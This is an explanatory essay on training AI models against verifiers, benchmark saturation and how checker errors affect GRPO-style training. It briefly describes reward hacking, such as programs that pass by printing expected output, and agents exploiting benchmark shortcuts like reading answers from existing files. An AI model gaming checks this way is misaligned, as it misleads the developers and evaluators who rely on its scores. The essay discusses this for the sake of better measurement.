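# Ground truth beyond saturated benchmarks: can reinforcement learning against verifiers keep AI progress meaningful?

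## Benchmarks, verifiers and the meaning of ground truth

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checking procedure called the verifier scores each of an AI model's attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used RLVR for mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the checking.

The same idea may help with a problem in measurement. Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so near the top that their scores no longer separate them statistically. If a verifier can judge answers that nobody wrote down in advance, training and testing might both continue after human-written tests run out. How far they can continue depends on what the verifier checks.

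A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and can then produce text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides its development into stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine it, including through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or on a check of whether the output is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

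Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use such training tasks. They describe each task as a prompt and a grader. For example, the prompt asks the model to fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. The grader scores the model's attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to favour attempts that score well.

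*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the verifier a compact definition. It is a function V(x, y) that takes a problem x and a proposed solution y and returns either Reject or Pass. Such a function can go wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a wrong solution, and a false rejection refuses a correct one. The paper's own aim is to catch as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the rate of false rejections under a small limit τ:

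maximise Pr[Reject | y invalid], subject to Pr[Reject | y valid] ≤ τ.

In that formula, "valid" and "invalid" refer to the ground truth, the fact that determines whether an answer is right, regardless of the model's answer or the judge's verdict. A verifier is a method for checking an answer against that fact, and some verifiers are more accurate than others.

### Four sources of a verdict

A verdict can come from a person's judgement, a stored answer key, a mechanical check such as running a program, or an event in the world. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, classified verifiers by who or what does the checking: people, programs, oracles, communities. Here the source of the verdict matters more than the type of checker, because the same computer can look up an answer in a list or test a proof line by line.

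People can judge nearly anything, including essays and medical advice, but they disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward for the same answer therefore varies with the rater, so the model learns from a noisy signal. The paper also shows that where the disagreement is irreducible, no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate.

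Developers often replace the human rater with a second language model. This saves labour, but the standard is still human opinion, and the model adds errors of its own. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI judge for systems that operate a computer for a user. The evidence that it works is that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In the same comparison with people, two earlier AI judges had false-pass rates of at least 45% and at least 22%.

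An answer key removes disagreement during grading. A program can compare the probabilities a model assigns to options A to D, or extract the final answer from the model's text and check for an exact match. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that this extraction introduced formatting bugs. More fundamentally, an answer key can cover only questions whose answers someone already knows.

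A Sudoku solution can be checked without such a person. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. The solver may have to try and discard a great many candidates, but a program can check a finished grid by going through 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the printed clues are still in place. The program doesn't need a copy of the solution, so it also works on a puzzle that nobody has solved.

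Computer science has a general form of this contrast. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) lists Sudoku among the tasks that take exponential time to solve and polynomial time to check. The exponential time applies to the best known methods for large grids, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The gap is still wide enough to be useful in practice. When the paper tested language models as checkers, the ratio of checking accuracy to solving accuracy was higher on two sets of mathematics problems, a family of logic puzzles and Sudoku than on the other tasks, and checking improved results more on them.

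Formal proofs are like Sudoku in this respect. A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says it "cannot be flattered".

Ground truth can also come from real-world events whose outcomes nobody knew beforehand, such as whether a forecast comes true or a new alloy bears a load. The problem is often how long it takes to learn the outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

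What people already know limits what they can verify with human judgement and answer keys, but it need not limit mechanical checks and events. Raters cannot vouch for an idea whose merit they fail to see, and nobody can use an answer key to check a result that has not been found yet. People can still recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves, and a model trained on questions with known answers may go on to answer questions whose answers nobody knows.

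Mechanical checks also depend on people, who choose the rules. A Sudoku checker with a mistake in its rules would accept incorrect grids. The term "verifiable" now covers more than checks against rules like Sudoku's. Barber and Denain describe a training task on an imitation financial terminal, where the grader compares the model's figures with the correct ones, and a spreadsheet task, where the grader compares the output with a reference solution. Both graders run automatically but depend on an answer key.

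### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the gap between solving and checking into a prediction. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposed that training AI on a task gets easier in direct proportion to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

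1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, and does more than sort them into right and wrong.

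Tasks vary widely on these counts. Wei's example of a task that is easy to check is building a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks take far longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases makes checking it quick.

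Some measurements support the premise that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) models made to find an answer on the web with the number they made to verify one. Verification took fewer calls on most of the benchmarks, and the difference was larger for harder tasks.

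*Hard2Verify* (2025) had models review their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reviewer that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right. A higher share therefore shows only some ability to spot errors.

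Despite its name, verifier's law is a conjecture. Nobody has defined units in which ease of training could be proportional to verifiability, and the essay offers no proof. Wei argues from history that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Few well-known tasks are therefore hard to verify, which leaves little to compare the successes with. His better argument is that a fast, clean check lets a neural network take many training steps, each of which carries a lot of information.

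Much also depends on the phrase "possible to solve." Suppose the task is to find the two factors of a number made by multiplying two enormous primes. One multiplication checks any answer, but every wrong guess scores zero, which gives no hint of how close it came. Barber and Denain's interviewees say that in practice a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and several of them want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Wei's fifth condition, which he says most benchmarks don't meet, matters most in cases like this. His narrower prediction, that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, can at least be proved wrong.

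### Reward from the environment

Verifier's law concerns which tasks AI will master. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the bolder claim that AI can surpass human knowledge by learning from rewards that don't depend on human opinion. They argue that learning from human text gives a model broad competence, but such text, by definition, doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They add that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

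Silver and Sutton argue that human feedback doesn't solve this because it usually takes the form of "prejudgement", in which an expert rates what the system proposes before anyone has seen the consequences. The system then can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues, which limits its performance. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise in the environment, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured carbon dioxide for a system that works on global warming.

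On this view, people can still supply such a signal if they judge after experiencing the consequences. Someone who has eaten the cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe on paper does not.

They support the argument with a thought experiment. A system that had learned from human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one from 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, but a system that only imitates its contemporaries cannot get beyond their way of thinking.

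This is persuasive as a point about where new knowledge comes from. The evidence that machines can gain knowledge the same way is narrower, because it comes from games and formal proof, which have complete and exact rules. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof, which learned by producing formal proofs for a machine to check. They concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones. Their claim that the next generation will do so is a confident forecast.

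Grounded signals are also proxies for what people want. A tutor that maximises exam results may teach only what the exam tests. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines several signals and that users can correct when they are dissatisfied, which brings human judgement back in at a higher level. They admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people intend, and that physical experience is slow, since a new drug still has to go through trials.

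RLVR as developers now practise it implements only part of this programme. Silver and Sutton want systems that keep learning through a long stream of experience. In May 2026 Sutton was still arguing that the key to true AI is learning continually after deployment, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

### Training a model and measuring it

A verifier's scores can be used to change a model through training or only to measure its performance. Often the same software does both. Barber and Denain report that a single environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or as a source of worked examples for a model to imitate. An employee at one startup estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

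Using the same verifier for training and measurement can make its errors look like progress. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes programs that print the expected output without computing it. Training against it will make such programs more common, and measuring with it will record the change as an improvement. The score needs an independent check, on fresh tasks or by a different method, before anyone can read it as a gain in ability. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao argued that evaluation now becomes more important than training, because a single training recipe has begun to work across very different tasks.

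The conflict hardly matters when a system finds a solution nobody had before, because the solution has value even if the system can do nothing else. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to a stated problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. But such a solution is only weak evidence of the system's general ability.

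### Two senses of meaningful progress

Progress on a benchmark can be meaningful in two senses. A difference in scores can reflect a difference in ability, and that ability can matter outside the test. Scores stop reflecting differences in ability when a benchmark is saturated. The same happens with contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions and can repeat the answers from memory.

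The International AI Safety Report uses "evaluation gap" for failures of the latter kind, in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. It cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an interview with the institute's benchmarking team, likewise discusses saturation and the "benchmark-reality gap" as separate topics. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores and reward signals can both improve while the abilities they are supposed to represent remain uncertain.

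A test can satisfy either sense without satisfying the other. A saturated spelling test may still cover a skill that people use every day. Sudoku scores, by contrast, could go on separating good solvers from better ones for years, because a researcher can generate larger and harder grids indefinitely and a short program can check every answer. The researcher would still have to test the better solver on repairing software or planning an experiment to find out whether it is also better at those tasks.

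## Why fixed test sets stop telling models apart

Suppose the five best models on a benchmark score between 93% and 95%. They may all have mastered the task, or the test may be too crude to show which of them is best, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Scores can converge for several reasons, often at once, and fixing one may not fix another.

### How scores bunch at the top

The simplest cause is that all the leading models master the ability being tested. Once they can all add three-digit numbers, no redesign of a test of three-digit addition will separate them. A fixed test doesn't get harder as models improve, so the same will happen to a test of any ability that models eventually acquire.

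Developers also adapt their systems to tests they use repeatedly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. A developer runs the agent on the benchmark, studies its failures, and changes the prompt, the time limits or the way it recovers from errors. Each change may be sensible, but after enough rounds the agent suits the quirks and answer formats of that one benchmark, and part of its score reflects the tuning. This can happen even if no questions have leaked.

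Contamination by leaked questions inflates scores more directly, because developers train models on web pages that include public test items. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from earlier work. Schaeffer showed in 2023 that training a model directly on test questions gives nearly perfect scores. Balloccu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seen about 4.7 million benchmark items. Deng and colleagues, also in 2024, removed pieces of benchmark questions, and GPT-4 and Claude restored the missing text so accurately that they had probably seen it before.

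Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%. A model that scores 98% on the same test must have matched some of the wrong answers, which is good reason to suspect that it had access to the key. Faulty grading programs have a similar effect. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, reject working code.

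The last cause is sampling error. A score s on n questions estimates what the model can do, with a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). At 94% on 400 questions, that is 1.2 percentage points. The test would need about 4,000 questions for a gap between 94% and 95% to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can reduce that number. But gaps between models still shrink near the ceiling, and halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

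An unlimited supply of computer-generated Sudoku puzzles would eliminate the problems of leaks and small samples, but developers could still tune a model specifically to Sudoku.

### Measuring saturation

In a study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the ceiling, the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. Stagnation can end when someone finds a better way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example in their conference slides, also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, since models can all match people and still differ measurably from one another.

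The study measures saturation with an index, S, which compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in their scores. Call the two scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions. For a benchmark with n items, the calculation first sets an effective size m = √n, and then:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error, SE. If the models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls to 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and to about 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

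On a benchmark of 400 items, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The effective size is 20, so SE is √(0.0475/20 + 0.0651/20), or 7.5 percentage points. The 2-point gap is therefore 0.27 standard errors (R = 0.27), and S is about 0.93, which is very high. With 10,000 items and the same two scores, the effective size is 100, SE falls to 3.4 points, and R rises to 0.60. S is then about 0.70, which is still at the bottom edge of the "high" band even though the test is 25 times as large.

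That happens because the formula uses the square root of n. With n itself, as in the ordinary formula, S would be 0.24 on 400 items. On 10,000 items, the same 2-point gap would be six standard errors wide and S would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and plain n would have made the largest ones look almost immune to saturation.

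Correcting by the square root is defensible, though nothing in the data singles it out as the right correction. Items in a benchmark often resemble each other, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent questions would. Some noise, such as the effect of prompt wording, also doesn't shrink as items are added.

The table shows how much R depends on the choice of n. The first columns come from the study, and the last recalculates R from the study's figures using plain n.

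| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | R with √n | S | R with plain n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common mistakes) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
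| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

The study's threshold for a real difference between two models is R above 1.96. None of the five benchmarks reaches it when the formula uses the square root. Even Humanity's Last Exam falls short, although 11 points separate first from fifth and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as still separating models strongly. Three of the five easily exceed the threshold with plain n. MATH-500 and LiveBench fall short with either formula, so the evidence that they no longer separate the top models is solid. LiveCodeBench is either highly saturated or clearly informative, depending on the formula.

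LiveBench also shows that the index doesn't fully match the definition. Its top models cluster around 79%, well short of full marks, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation, yet it has the highest S of the five. The index uses the best score achieved so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the estimated ceiling. S therefore measures only how tightly the top models cluster, and readers have to check the scores to tell saturation from stagnation.

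### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others from highly cited papers and from searches for missing kinds of test. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, language, format and known faults.

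On the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends heavily on the use of the square root of n. When the team recalculated S with plain n, only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. Using plain n can only lower S, so the other 49 must have moved to a lower band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but a poor basis for saying that half of all benchmarks are saturated.

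Age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This raw trend isn't statistically significant, but the evidence for an age effect was stronger in a regression that included all the recorded properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from developers repeatedly tuning models to the same benchmark, but say their data can't prove this. Models have also had more time to master an older benchmark's tasks, so an age effect would appear even without such tuning.

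Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but some of this correlation follows from the formula for S, which includes the number of items. If two benchmarks have identical scores, the larger one automatically gets the lower index. This adjustment is still useful, since a larger test measures more finely.

The study's most surprising result is that it found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though many designers keep their test questions private so that models can't memorise them. But Akhtar and colleagues count only eight private benchmarks in one version of the paper and four in another. If half of eight benchmarks were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 20% to 80%, so secrecy could still help a great deal or do harm.

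The slides go further and list private test sets under "myth busting". The data support only a weaker claim, that the study did not find a protective effect. Still, secrecy alone is probably not enough. Hiding the questions prevents memorisation, but models can still master the task, and developers who know what kind of question to expect can still prepare for it.

Several other popular ideas did no better:

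- Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options.
- Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.
- Highly cited benchmarks looked more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for age.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but the claim is more tentative in the body because the crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and it is hard to control fully for age in such a small sample.

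Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as leaked items, wrong labels or ambiguous questions. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, as one would expect if models exploit such flaws. But they were also 21 months older on average, and people find more faults in a test they have had longer to examine. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Determining how much each cause contributed to any one benchmark's saturation requires going through its items.

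All of these results come from public leaderboards, which are often out of date and where developers may report only some of their scores. The results describe one point in time, and models may soon do well on the tests that looked hard then.

### Two tests of 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

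The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, including the easier ones.

Those errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if they were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and every one of them made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored close to 60% on the original set, far above the 5% that models managed. Left uncorrected, the errors might later have made scores level off below 100%, and observers could easily have mistaken a flaw in the test for a limit of the models.

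Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts a model in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, the Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

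The same model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools and memory. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. The Foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI says that the model "saturates" the test.

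The 99.9% score is the right one for judging what the best available system can do, and the 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. Neither would make ARC-AGI-3 saturated as Akhtar and colleagues define it, because their definition requires several top models to be indistinguishable. A benchmark still separates models well when one scores 99.9% and its rivals score far less.

### What a saturated benchmark can still show

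Some researchers don't regard saturation as a failure. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral because, if a benchmark properly measures a clearly defined ability, near-perfect scores mean that models have acquired it. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". In his view, even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number.

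He also thinks careful work can delay saturation. GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and tested on each other, came out at the end of 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model existed. By his account, it wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025, about two years later.

This reply is right about what a good test can establish, but it depends on the test being good. A near-perfect score on leaked or badly marked questions proves little. Even a sound benchmark, once saturated, shows only that models have passed a certain level, not how far beyond it they are. Researchers have to investigate separately whether the high scores reflect real ability.

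Nadgir and colleagues did so for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 26.7% of these tasks with CORE-Agent, the harness that the benchmark's creators supplied. Later the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code that came close to full marks after he corrected a few grading errors by hand.

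Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs instead of retiring the benchmark and writing a harder one, which is the usual response. A language model flagged suspicious steps, and people checked them. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong recorded answers, malformed questions and tasks that nobody could solve. In 20 tasks they found shortcuts, such as a result that the agent could read from an existing file without running anything. These faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents failed before reaching them. The team corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks in the revised benchmark.

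Scores stayed high after the repairs. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38, so shortcuts can't have been the main reason for the original saturation. The revised benchmark has too few tasks to rank the leading agents by accuracy. Each task is worth 2.6 percentage points, and an agent that solves 38 has a 95% confidence interval of 86.8% to 99.5%.

The team also tested agents on 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, to see whether the ability carried over. The top five agents again scored near the ceiling, with the best four between 94.7% and 100%. This is encouraging, but 19 tasks are very few, and the team's last round of checks could only raise scores. That round examined the tasks that agents had got wrong and removed five of them as faulty, but it wouldn't have caught any faulty tasks that agents had passed.

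The agents still differed, mostly in how they reached their answers and how much that cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 (on its high reasoning setting) both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. For a laboratory with thousands of papers to check, that saving matters more than another point of accuracy.

The harness also made a large difference here. GPT-5.4 on its medium setting solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so that harness was not simply worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with two different harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so the identical scores came from quite different sets of failures.

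Part of the explanation is how agents dealt with broken code. They succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of a fault, but only 67.8% of the time when they gave up on the original program and rewrote it. Agents running in CORE-Agent were more likely to rewrite. Harder cases may have led agents to rewrite, but the difference in success rates was about as large on tasks where both approaches occurred.

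Repeated runs revealed a weakness that the accuracy figures did not show. The team ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at identifying the failed runs, so a scientist could not use it to tell which answers were likely to be wrong.

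Finally, the team tested whether an agent helps a person do the work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without generative AI. The team estimates that the unassisted sessions took 2.11 times as long. The true speed-up is probably larger, because five unassisted sessions reached the three-hour limit and no assisted sessions did. The agent did essentially everything itself in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions.

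The experiment was small, and the participants had helped design it. It showed that people with an agent finished sooner, but not whether their results were correct, because the 20 papers, unlike the benchmark, came with no verified record of what their code should produce.

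## How a model is trained against a verifier, and what checker errors do

Training against a verifier repeats one short procedure many times. A widely used version is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that model skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples and learned only from rule-based rewards, such as those for matching the right answer or producing code that ran correctly.

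### One training step

For each problem, a GRPO step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, say eight. They differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random.
2. The verifier scores each answer, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is called the answer's advantage.
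5. It adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If rᵢ is the score of answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose two of the eight answers pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

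A pass counts more when fewer of the other answers pass. It gets +2.65 if the other seven fail, but only +0.38 if six of them also pass. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well the main model would normally do on a problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right result, training reinforces both. Most versions of this training limit how far one update can change a word's probability, and some add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

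Researchers disagree about dividing by the standard deviation in step 4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the division inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO therefore omits it. But even with the division, a lopsided group has less total effect than an evenly split one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of a group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 when four of eight answers pass and 0.33 when one does. A group with one pass therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

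### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the differences from the average and the standard deviation are all 0. *ExTra* (2026) notes that standard GRPO then sets the advantages to zero. The model learns nothing from the scores, despite the computing time spent generating the answers.

If the success rate is p, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 50% this is less than 1%. At p = 1% it is about 92%, so only about 8% of groups contain a pass. Likewise, at p = 99% only about 8% contain a fail. When the success rate is below about 8% or above about 92%, most groups of eight have identical scores and so provide no training signal.

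A fixed set of training problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, just as a fixed test does. In more and more groups, every answer passes, and the scores no longer show which answers were better. Problems that are too hard are just as useless at the start of training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that in one set of experiments, 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training.

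*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. A weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the lack of training signal from those problems hurt performance.

### Keeping the problems informative

The simplest response is to discard the unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples problems until the batch is full. This stops useless groups from diluting an update, but it doesn't make hard problems more informative. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter mostly discards the hardest problems, those at the limit of the model's ability, and proposes sampling more answers where successes are rare. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 answers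 has about a 47% chance of containing a pass, compared with 8% for a group of eight, but the model has to generate eight times as many answers per problem.

Developers can also replace problems that have become too easy with harder ones. For some subjects, a program can generate these without limit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the number of terms and digits so that the models began with a success rate of about 20% and could reach about 90%. The models practised 32,000 different sums, each only once. This works well for arithmetic because the program that writes a problem can also compute its answer, but most subjects have no such program.

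A curriculum orders the problems so that the model gets hard ones only when it has some chance of solving them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) applies the idea to whole subjects, with reinforcement learning on mathematics first and broader reasoning afterwards.

Another remedy is to give hard problems more weight. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a paper at the ICML conference, reports that a model that began with almost no ability reached about 80% accuracy with this weighting and 74% with standard methods. Models that were already fairly good performed about the same either way. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead gives extra weight only to correct answers to hard problems, and reports gains on seven mathematics benchmarks. But this extra weight can't help until the model has produced a correct answer.

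Partial credit can help even before then. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) scores a program by the share of its tests that it passes. Eight programs that each fail at least one test may still earn different scores, because some pass two tests out of three and others pass none. Wei listed this kind of graded reward among his conditions for verifiability.

An extra score may measure something other than progress. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for varied answers, which restores differences in score within a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. In such a group, the model learns only to vary its answers.

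### Why harder tasks need stricter verifiers

Giving a model harder problems also makes the verifier's mistakes more important. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, the false-pass rate. Out of N attempts, the verifier accepts pN correct answers and (1 − p)fN wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

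p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The table shows what happens to 100,000 attempts when f is 1%. The last column gives the false-pass rate at which 99% of accepted answers would be correct.

| Success rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct | False-pass rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | about 50% | about 1 in 10,000 |
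| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | about 9% | about 1 in 100,000 |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but a much smaller share of the answers it accepts are correct on the hard problems, because the model solves them less often. To keep that share constant, the verifier's false-pass rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the model's success rate. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because true and false passes increase in the same proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about systems that keep trying until an answer passes.

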